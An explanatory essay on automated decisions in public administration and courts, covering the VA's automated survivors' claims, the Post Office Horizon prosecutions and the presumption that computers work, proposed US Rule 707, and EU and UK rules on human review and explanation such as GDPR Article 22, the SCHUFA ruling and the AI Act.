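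A higher court can correct a whole system because lower courts and officials follow its rulings, but it can also spread a mistake for the same reason. Carney's decisions were right but bound nobody outside the cases he heard, while the Council of State's strict reading reached every district court in the Netherlands. When the Council eventually adopted a milder rule, that rule spread in the same way.

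Reviewing everyone's case also has drawbacks. Michigan had to re-examine tens of thousands of files, some almost four years old, and letters about the new decisions did not always arrive. The post office returned the letter the agency sent to Mendyk in October 2016. She later settled with the agency and agreed to pay $6,793.70.

### American veterans' claims in 2026

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) divides the work between software and employees differently for one kind of claim. When a veteran dies because of an injury or illness connected to military service, the surviving family can receive a monthly payment. Software scans the application and death certificate, applies fixed rules, and can grant the payment and write the letter without human involvement. Claims it cannot grant go to an employee, so the software never refuses anyone and avoids the worst feature of MiDAS.

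The department's public assurances concern disability claims, which come from living veterans rather than survivors. An official told a congressional hearing that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee", according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. That statement is compatible with fully automated grants to survivors, but a listener could easily miss the distinction. The department's modernisation plan for Congress did not mention the fully automated grants either, although a 2022 law required the plan to address the principle that claims should not be automated from start to finish.

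The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a sample of 160 automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024. The evidence supported most of the grants, but the inspectors estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 decisions or letters had a legal or procedural deficiency. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, and at least 7,000 notices left out the findings in the family's favour.

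These omissions can matter even to a family that has received its money, because a favourable finding, such as that the death was connected to military service, binds later decision-makers unless they can show a clear error. If the department reopens the case in five years, a family without that finding in writing may have trouble showing what the department had already accepted. The department, however, maintains that its automated decisions comply with the law and that the rules set no minimum number of favourable findings.

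Some grants were wrong as well. The inspectors found errors affecting payment in 9 of the 160 sampled cases and estimated at least $2.7 million in improper payments over the year, in overpayments and underpayments combined. WFDD (2026) describes one case in which the system granted a claim because the veteran had a service-connected diagnosis of hypertension. The death certificate listed the cause of death as pulmonary hypertension, which is a different disease. An employee with medical training might have caught the error, but no employee had to check the claim. An appeal was also unlikely to reveal it, because families rarely appeal a decision to pay them.

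The only remaining safeguard was the department's own quality checks. Reviewers of ordinary claims used a checklist covering the evidence, the reasoning and the notice. The checklist for automated claims mainly covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right outcome, so a reviewer could complete it without noticing that a letter lacked its favourable findings. The department argues that the two lists should differ because software does not vary from case to case as people do. That justifies checking fewer automated letters, but it hardly justifies leaving out legal requirements, since a fault in the template will appear in every letter.

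In April 2020 an analyst reported through the department's defect-tracking system that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. Staff decided that the letter and the decision together met the legal requirement, and closed the report the same month without changing anything. One of the requirements that the software had been failing was to give a fuller written explanation. When the inspectors raised their findings in March 2025, the department removed that requirement from its manual for all survivors' claims, including those that employees decide. The inspectors checked 20 more automated decisions from that autumn and found similar errors. The department has since agreed to revise the checklist and planned to improve the letters on a new platform by the end of October 2026.

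## Computer evidence before juries in the Post Office Horizon prosecutions

Inspectors could later read an analyst's 2020 report of the fault in the American veterans' letters, but few of the people the British Post Office prosecuted over missing money ever saw a comparable record. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the accounting software that Post Office branches used from 1999, and its engineers logged the faults they found. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, the courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon's figures.

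### How a shortfall became a crime

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run post office branches under contract, often alongside a shop. Horizon recorded each transaction at the counter and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. The subpostmaster then counted the cash. If Horizon's figure was higher, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay it.

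Suppose a branch has £8,000 in its safe and a customer deposits £2,000, but a fault makes Horizon record the deposit twice. Horizon shows £12,000, but the subpostmaster counts £10,000. No money is missing, but she has to submit accounts that balance before she can start the next trading period. She can put in £2,000 of her own or falsely declare that the safe holds £12,000. If she does the latter and auditors arrive a month later, they will find an apparent £2,000 shortfall and a signed false declaration that seems to conceal it.

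False accounting was much easier to prove than theft, because the declaration was false even if the debt was not real. Prosecutors often charged both offences. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding prison, so no jury examined Horizon in their cases.

### From section 69 to a presumption

Until 2000, a party relying on a computer-produced document in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, quoted in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), set this requirement. It also made a statement in the document inadmissible if there were reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate.

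The Law Commission recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it, and Parliament did so in 1999. Since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts have applied a common-law (judge-made) presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. The Post Office had argued for the change during the commission's consultation, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

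The same article reports criticism from Paul Marshall, a barrister who has written extensively about the presumption. He says the commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are either obvious to the operator or the operator's own fault. That assumption fails when, for example, the software records a deposit twice. Mason (2025) objects in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that the commission reasoned from breath-test devices. Police can check a breath-test device against a sample of known strength, but nobody can check a network of thousands of branches that way.

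In principle, a defendant needs only a little evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, as Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains, and the prosecution must then prove the record's reliability to the criminal standard. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults in Horizon. A subpostmaster needed their records to raise a doubt, but had trouble persuading anyone that she should see them unless she could already raise a specific one.

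Section 69 was a weaker safeguard than its wording suggests. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from 1993, the House of Lords held that a store detective's evidence was enough to show that the shop's tills had been working. By the same standard, a Fujitsu engineer's evidence would presumably have been enough for Horizon.

### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra ran the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, where auditors found a shortfall of more than £70,000 in January 2008. She admitted false accounting but denied theft, and was tried before Judge N. A. Stewart and a jury at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010. Her case is unusually well documented because a law journal published the trial transcript, *Regina v Seema Misra* (2015).

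In March 2010, before the jury sat, the Post Office lawyer Jarnail Singh asked Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, to find the "shortest span" of transaction logs that would "disprove or rebut" the defence expert's conclusions, according to The Independent. The same month, the defence asked a judge to stop the case as an abuse of process. The judge refused without hearing evidence or making findings of fact.

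In May the defence expert, Professor Charles McLachlan, asked for material about the central Horizon system and estimated that he would need 42 hours to work through it. The prosecuting barrister, Warwick Tatford, told the defence that he would disclose nothing more unless it applied to the court. In his note of the hearing (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Regina Misra attendance note for the case listed on 7/5/2010*), Tatford recorded that Judge Critchlow thought the 42 hours would be a complete waste of public money.

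At the trial, McLachlan could therefore suggest ways Horizon might have gone wrong but could not test most of them. Jenkins, who had helped to build the system, gave evidence for the prosecution on the fourth day. The jury heard about one fault, which had affected a branch in Falkirk, but Jenkins said that Fujitsu had fixed it and that he had found no sign of it at West Byfleet.

Summing up, the judge told the jurors that there was no direct evidence of Misra taking any money. No camera had recorded her doing so, and nobody had found unexplained cash or spending. He also asked whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was tried, tested and fundamentally reliable. The jury found her guilty of theft on 21 October. Three weeks later the judge sentenced Misra, who was pregnant, to fifteen months in prison.

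The jury did not hear about another fault, which had hidden discrepancies at about 40 branches. Jenkins had described it in a note that reached the Post Office's lawyers on the Friday before the trial, but nobody gave the note to the defence. The fault was in a newer version of Horizon than the one Misra had used, so it could not have caused her losses. But it would have given her barrister a recent example of Horizon's accounts going wrong, and Jenkins was about to tell the jury that the system worked. The jurors also did not know that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster noticing.

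Tatford later told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that he had been in charge of "a difficult disclosure exercise that failed". He wondered whether he should have insisted on an independent expert. Jenkins said that the Post Office "clearly" wanted him to say everything was perfect, but that he did not think he had said so (BBC, *IT expert 'pressurised' by Post Office over evidence*, 2024).

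### How the courts and Parliament undid the convictions

Individual defendants had challenged Horizon for years without rebutting the presumption. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, argues that the software's unreliability would have stayed hidden without *Bates v Post Office*, a civil claim that 555 people brought together. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. Unlike the Misra jury, he had thousands of Fujitsu's fault records, and an expert on each side had studied them at length.

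In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it in *Hamilton v Post Office*, including Misra's. In those 39 cases, the prosecution had depended on Horizon's data, and the Post Office had failed to investigate the system properly or disclose what it knew. The judges held that the trials had been unfair and, more unusually, that bringing the prosecutions at all had been an affront to justice. They upheld the other three convictions because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to them.

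In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Jenkins had not told the courts about faults he knew of in Horizon. Misra did not learn of that advice until her appeal was under way.

Appeals were a slow way to deal with hundreds of convictions. Some of the convicted people had died, and others did not want to go back to court. Parliament therefore passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which on 24 May 2024 quashed the remaining convictions that met set conditions, such as the offence and its date. No judge looked at the evidence in each case. Ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some people who had stolen money, because the alternative was to leave many innocent people waiting. The Act did not cover convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld.

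Solicitors Journal counts more than 700 wrongful convictions, roughly the number from the Post Office's own prosecutions. The higher published figure of more than 900 also includes cases brought by other prosecutors.

Nobody has yet gone to prison for their part in these prosecutions. Police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution when Computer Weekly published *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warn that without more money the work could take up to five years longer. The Post Office is also opposing appeals by people convicted on the evidence of Capture, an earlier accounting program. Flinders, in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, quotes its chairman explaining that those cases seem to include evidence that did not come from the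 software. The board that advises the government on compensation replied that the Post Office has a blatant conflict of interest.

### What a jury can check

Even jurors who are good at judging people, as they are supposed to be, can tell from a witness's manner at most whether he believes what he is saying. An engineer can sincerely believe that a system is sound while it records deposits twice. At Misra's trial, the jury sat directly opposite Jenkins so that they could see and hear him as well as possible, as her barrister reminded him when she questioned him at the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024).

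A jury can also choose between experts, as long as both have seen the same material. It can make some use of a fault log if the prosecution discloses the log and somebody explains which entries could have affected the branch. It cannot run the software or look for documents that neither side has produced.

Some juries acquitted the defendant. Suzanne Palmer, a subpostmaster in Essex, stood trial for false accounting in 2007. The jurors asked what she was meant to do if she disagreed with Horizon's figure, a question that needed no technical knowledge. The Post Office had no good answer, and the jury found her not guilty. But the Post Office kept prosecuting other subpostmasters.

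Jurors also see one case at a time. Mayer Brown reports 90 convictions in the eleven years before 1999, about 8 a year, and more than 50 a year afterwards. Either subpostmasters had suddenly become much less honest or something was wrong with the accounts. The Post Office could have noticed the increase, but a jury in Guildford had no reason to know about it.

For the same reason, jurors could easily have drawn too much from the claim that Horizon was robust. A hypothetical network of 14,000 branches that each close their accounts monthly would produce 168,000 sets of accounts a year. If the software created a false shortfall in one set in 10,000, there would be about 17 false shortfalls a year. If theft caused another 50 and every shortfall led to a prosecution, a quarter of the defendants would be innocent, even though a witness could truthfully tell each jury that the software was right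 99.99 per cent of the time.

English juries give no reasons, so nobody can say whether Misra's jurors trusted Horizon, believed Jenkins, or stopped believing her once they knew she had signed false accounts. A judge sitting alone would have had to explain the verdict, which would have helped Misra on appeal. But a judge without the fault records would also have been guessing, and it was a judge who thought that spending 42 hours looking for them would be a waste. According to Law360's *Gov't Keeps Judge-Only Trials For Complex Fraud Cases*, British ministers still plan to allow judge-only trials for complex fraud, though they cite the burden on jurors and not the lack of reasons.

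### How jurors weigh evidence from a machine

Experiments give some idea of how lay people treat this kind of evidence, though none of those described here used evidence from a faulty accounting program. In a 1992 study by the psychologist Gary Wells, participants decided whether a bus company was liable for running over a dog. Some learned that the company ran 80 per cent of the buses on that road. Others learned that an attendant had logged one of the company's buses just before the accident, and that his log was right 80 per cent of the time. Both groups thought it about 80 per cent likely that the company's bus was responsible, but far more people in the log group found the company liable. A Horizon printout is like the attendant's log in that it describes what supposedly happened at one branch, so jurors may convict on it even if they would hesitate to convict on a statistic.

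In 2001 Daniel Krauss and Bruce Sales had mock jurors in a death-penalty case listen to an expert predict whether the defendant would be dangerous. The expert based the prediction on either clinical judgment or a statistical formula. The clinical opinion influenced the jurors more, and neither cross-examination nor an opposing expert removed that preference.

However, people sometimes give more weight to an algorithm's judgment than to other people's. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same estimate and let them revise their answers. On average, participants moved 45 per cent of the way towards the estimate if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30 per cent if they thought it came from other people.

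Guessing a stranger's weight is very different from deciding whether to convict someone, so the size of that effect probably doesn't carry over to a courtroom. In Misra's case both tendencies would have favoured the prosecution, which had a computer-generated figure and an engineer to vouch for it. Researchers could test this more closely by presenting her trial to mock juries with and without the withheld fault records and comparing the verdicts.

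### The case for the presumption and the replies

The main argument for presuming that computers work is that they usually do. In 2022 the justice minister James Cartlidge declined to review the rule because it "has wide application and is rebuttable", as Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022) records. Prosecutors use computer evidence in many driving, fraud and sexual offence cases. If they had to prove each time that every device had worked, trials would take longer, and a guilty defendant could demand proof merely to cause delay. In its response, *Use of evidence generated by software*, CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, accepts the need for reform but asks that it not overburden the people who rely on such evidence.

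Most of that cost disappears if the prosecution has to prove reliability only when the defence raises a reasonable challenge. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, propose three tiers of scrutiny, with the burden of proof on the prosecution. Other countries already require more than England does. In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a minister's letter about France, Germany and India. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and criminal courts in both countries continue to function.

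The presumption can also be expensive. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the same debate that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position on Horizon, whereas McLachlan had asked for 42 hours.

A stronger argument for keeping the presumption is that it did not cause the scandal. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. *Hamilton* supports this argument, since the Court of Appeal mainly criticised the Post Office's investigations and disclosure. In Misra's trial, the prosecution called a witness to say that Horizon worked, so its evidence would probably have satisfied section 69 too.

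Even so, a prosecutor who has to prove that a system is reliable must ask its engineers what has gone wrong with it, and a named person must vouch for the answer. This requirement would do little to stop a determined liar, but it would help in the more common case where nobody on the prosecution's side has checked for faults.

### Reform in Britain

The British government reopened the question in January 2025 with a call for evidence that closed that April. The Ministry of Justice suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or an automated fraud alert. The reform would not cover text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings or data extracted from phones.

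In the House of Lords in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Parallel Parliament also prints the narrower clause she proposed the following month. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody could reasonably do so, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. Routine records would have been admitted as they are now, but Misra's challenge would have required the court to consider whether Horizon worked.

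She withdrew both proposals, and the bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026. Lord Arbuthnot understood that the minister, Baroness Levitt, meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts manage criminal cases. He complained that this left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant would make a case under the new process without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. McLachlan had faced the same difficulty in 2010.

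The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* describes plans for police to use AI in disclosure, to sort and summarise digital material that officers now review by hand. An average fraud case contains more than four million documents, so officers can hardly keep up. Software might find a fault report that a tired officer would miss, but it might also leave one out of a summary.

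### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge in an American federal court must find that an expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied, before admitting it. The rule does not clearly cover software output presented without an expert, such as a facial recognition match introduced by an officer who only ran the software. Proposed Rule 707 would apply much the same test to that output.

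In May 2025, a committee of judges and lawyers voted 8–1, with the Justice Department dissenting, to publish a draft rule on "machine-generated" evidence (Proskauer, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) objected that the term, taken literally, covered any computer printout. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant (LexVisio, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, 2026). Others feared that it would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this" (quoted in Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

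In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to recommend proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for now and redrafted it. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The committee planned further study, including a small conference in autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

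The redraft would not have helped someone in Misra's position, because it applies only where there is no expert witness, and the prosecution called Jenkins as one. It also replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Horizon added up transactions, so its shortfall figures would probably fall outside the rule.

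## European rules on human involvement and explanation

European data protection law applies to any automated processing of personal data, whether a program predicts behaviour or only adds up figures, so its drafters, unlike those of the American Rule 707, did not have to define artificial intelligence. Its main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018.

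### When a human signature matters

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the result.

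Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on whether a decision is "solely" automated. If a European agency had run Michigan's MiDAS program, its overnight fraud findings would have been solely automated, and the agency would have needed a law that authorised them and protected claimants. If a caseworker had pressed "confirm" on each finding, the agency could have argued that a person made the decision and that Article 22 did not apply, even though the claimants would have been no better off.

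Article 22 doesn't define how much the person has to do. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection regulators said that a token gesture is not enough. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The caseworker who only presses "confirm" would not meet this standard, but somebody would have to prove that this is all she does, and the file will often show just her name and a time.

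Police and criminal courts fall under a separate EU directive, which sets a similar limit.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, found a way to apply Article 22 without examining what the human reviewer did. The case is usually called the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency involved, which estimates how likely people are to repay a loan.

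A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

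If the credit score could not count as a decision, OQ had nobody to ask for an explanation of it. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had not made a decision. The lender, which had made one, generally wouldn't know how the score worked.

The Court of Justice closed this gap by treating the score as the decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that produces it makes an automated decision.

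A bank employee's signature therefore doesn't exempt SCHUFA from Article 22, since it comes after the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling as covering banks whose staff take part in the process but follow the score almost every time. SCHUFA can score people lawfully only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant paragraph regulates how companies use scores, not how they produce them. The Court of Justice also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected never objects.

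The court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Other courts will have to make their own findings, and it is hard to measure how "strongly" a lender relies on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its staff may have approved the refusals without reading anything, or they may have studied every file and agreed with the score 970 times. In the Dane County bail trial, commissioners often agreed with recommendations they had never seen. A similar trial could measure how much a credit score influences a bank's decisions, but few banks or agencies have any reason to run one.

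The test could also reward bad review. If staff overrode a quarter of low scores at random, the score would look much less decisive, but the bank's decisions would be worse.

The ruling probably matters for public agencies too. If one body produces a fraud score and another stops a benefit because of it, the arrangement closely resembles OQ's case. It is less clear how the ruling applies when a single agency does both. The argument about missing information is then weaker, because the agency holds both the formula and the file, but its staff may still draw just as strongly on the score.

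### A refused phone contract in Vienna

Once a decision counts as automated, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her, by automated means, as not creditworthy enough.

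The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court held that this explanation was not enough. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had complied, although the agency had told CK nothing more since, so she had to sue again.

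There were also signs that the agency had given CK false information. That information, which included a score, suggested that her credit was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her not creditworthy enough for payments of €10 a month.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert thought, the agency should also list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

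The Court of Justice chose a different standard, holding that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because she has to understand the reasons well enough to contest the decision. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

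An invented example shows the difference. A credit agency estimates the probability *p* that a customer will fail to pay:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = −3 + 1.4*u* + 0.3*m*

Here *u* is the number of unpaid bills on record and *m* is the number of times the customer has moved in the past two years. The phone company refuses anyone whose probability is above 15 per cent. Anna Berger has one unpaid bill and has moved twice, so *z* is −1 and *p* is about 27 per cent. The formula is complete and accurate, but most customers would learn very little from it. The agency could write this instead:

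> The phone company refuses customers if we estimate that their risk of not paying is above 15 per cent. We put yours at 27 per cent. We used two facts about you: an unpaid electricity bill of €85 from March 2024, and two changes of address in the past two years. Without the bill, our estimate would have been 8 per cent, and the company would have accepted you. If you had not moved, it would have been 17 per cent, which is still too high. If you have paid the bill or it isn't yours, you can send us proof, and an employee who can change the result will look at it.

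If the bill belongs to another Anna Berger, she now knows what evidence to send. She still can't tell whether one unpaid bill of €85 deserves so much weight, because judging that would take data on many other customers. The letter is easy to write because the formula has only two inputs. An agency whose formula had 200 inputs would have to choose which changes to mention, and it could mention the bill but leave out that a different postcode would have had the same effect.

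Checking whether an explanation is true requires access to the information behind it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not keep a law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. Under this procedure, at least one independent body would have seen the weights behind Eric Loomis's score, which nobody in the Wisconsin courts saw.

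That body may need its own expert, as the Vienna court did. The process is also slow. More than five years passed between the federal court's judgment and the EU Court of Justice's ruling, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

### Which uses the AI Act covers

The explanation that CK won is available only for decisions that count as automated under Article 22. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, also covers decisions that people make with a system's help. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists, among others, systems for judging eligibility for public benefits, scoring people's credit, and helping judges to research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case.

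The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, treats a program that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a caseworker investigates every flag. The flag alone can delay or suspend a claim. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* also treats court software as high-risk if it drafts judgments, or if it analyses the facts of a case to select precedents and suggests how those precedents apply. Software that transcribes hearings or assigns cases to judges by workload is not high-risk.

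The Commission is more lenient about summaries. It exempts a program that summarises medical reports for a caseworker who decides on healthcare benefits, partly because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But people use summaries to avoid reading the reports, so the software makes the review that the exemption depends on less likely. The Commission is more careful about courts, and warns that a transcription tool could become high-risk if it also summarises the key arguments for the judge.

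The AI Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. It would therefore probably not cover some of the worst systems, such as MiDAS and Robodebt, which applied fixed rules. Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to both kinds of program.

### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must let overseers understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of what the article calls "automation bias".

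Awareness may not help much, since the students in Skitka's flight experiment were warned about their aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of this provision, discusses how hard the awareness duty is to enforce and argues that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can display a warning, but it doesn't control a caseworker's workload. Article 26 does require the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. However, the Act's general training duty became weaker in 2026. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains, organisations previously had to take measures to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently. Now they need only support the development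 of that understanding, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities. The Act does not require this for a fraud flag or a draft judgment.

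Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions that are based on the output of most kinds of listed high-risk system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so the right still applies when a caseworker signs it. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so CK would still use the GDPR.

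BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people effectively challenge AI decisions. The article requires only that they be "clear and meaningful". An agency might reply that the system "supported" the caseworker, which would be true whether she had checked the output against the payslips or followed it without opening the file. A more useful reply would include the system's recommendation, the other evidence she looked at, and whether that evidence led to the same conclusion.

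### Dates and a proposed change to Article 22

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for the uses listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The lawmakers' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

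Systems already in use by then are generally exempt from the new duties unless their design changes, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A benefits office that installs a fraud-scoring program in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before it had to meet Article 14.

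On paper, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has existed since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains it, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An agency could argue that nobody can use the right before then. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which anyone can already read. The claimant's reading fits the wording of the dates better, but a court could go either way.

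The Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, in a separate bill. The new text would list the conditions under which an organisation may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. This would change little, since the Court of Justice already reads the article as a prohibition with exceptions. A more important change would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. At present, a customer can argue that a phone company's automated decision was not "necessary" because its staff could have read her application. The new wording would rule out that argument. The Omnibus that passed in July 2026 amended the AI Act and two product-safety laws but left Article 22 unchanged.

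### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. Under these provisions, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

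The British statute now contains a standard for human involvement that EU regulators put only in guidelines, but the consequences of failing it are milder than in the EU. British organisations may make most significant decisions without any human involvement, as long as they inform the person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An agency whose caseworkers only press "confirm" may therefore be acting lawfully if it offers these safeguards, although a claimant may not get them until after her payments have stopped. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

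The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, has long advised that a reviewer's involvement must be active. Under its guidance on AI, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority to overrule it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This gives organisations some reason to keep evidence of what their reviewers did, such as notes of the documents they opened.

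The British test and the SCHUFA ruling can lead to different conclusions about the same office. Suppose a bank clerk spends twenty minutes on every application but always agrees with the credit score. Her involvement may well be meaningful under the British statute. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the credit agency could still have made an automated decision, because low scores almost always lead to refusals. The British test takes better account of careful work, but it is easier to satisfy with paperwork.

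### Measuring how well people review

A reviewer can have time, training and authority and still miss most of a system's errors. To measure how many she catches, an organisation has to give her cases whose right answers it already knows. It might mix 50 false fraud flags and 50 correct ones into a month's work without telling her which cases are tests. If she rejects 20 of the false flags and 5 of the correct ones, she catches 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the correct flags. The organisation must also make sure that no real claimant loses money because of the test.

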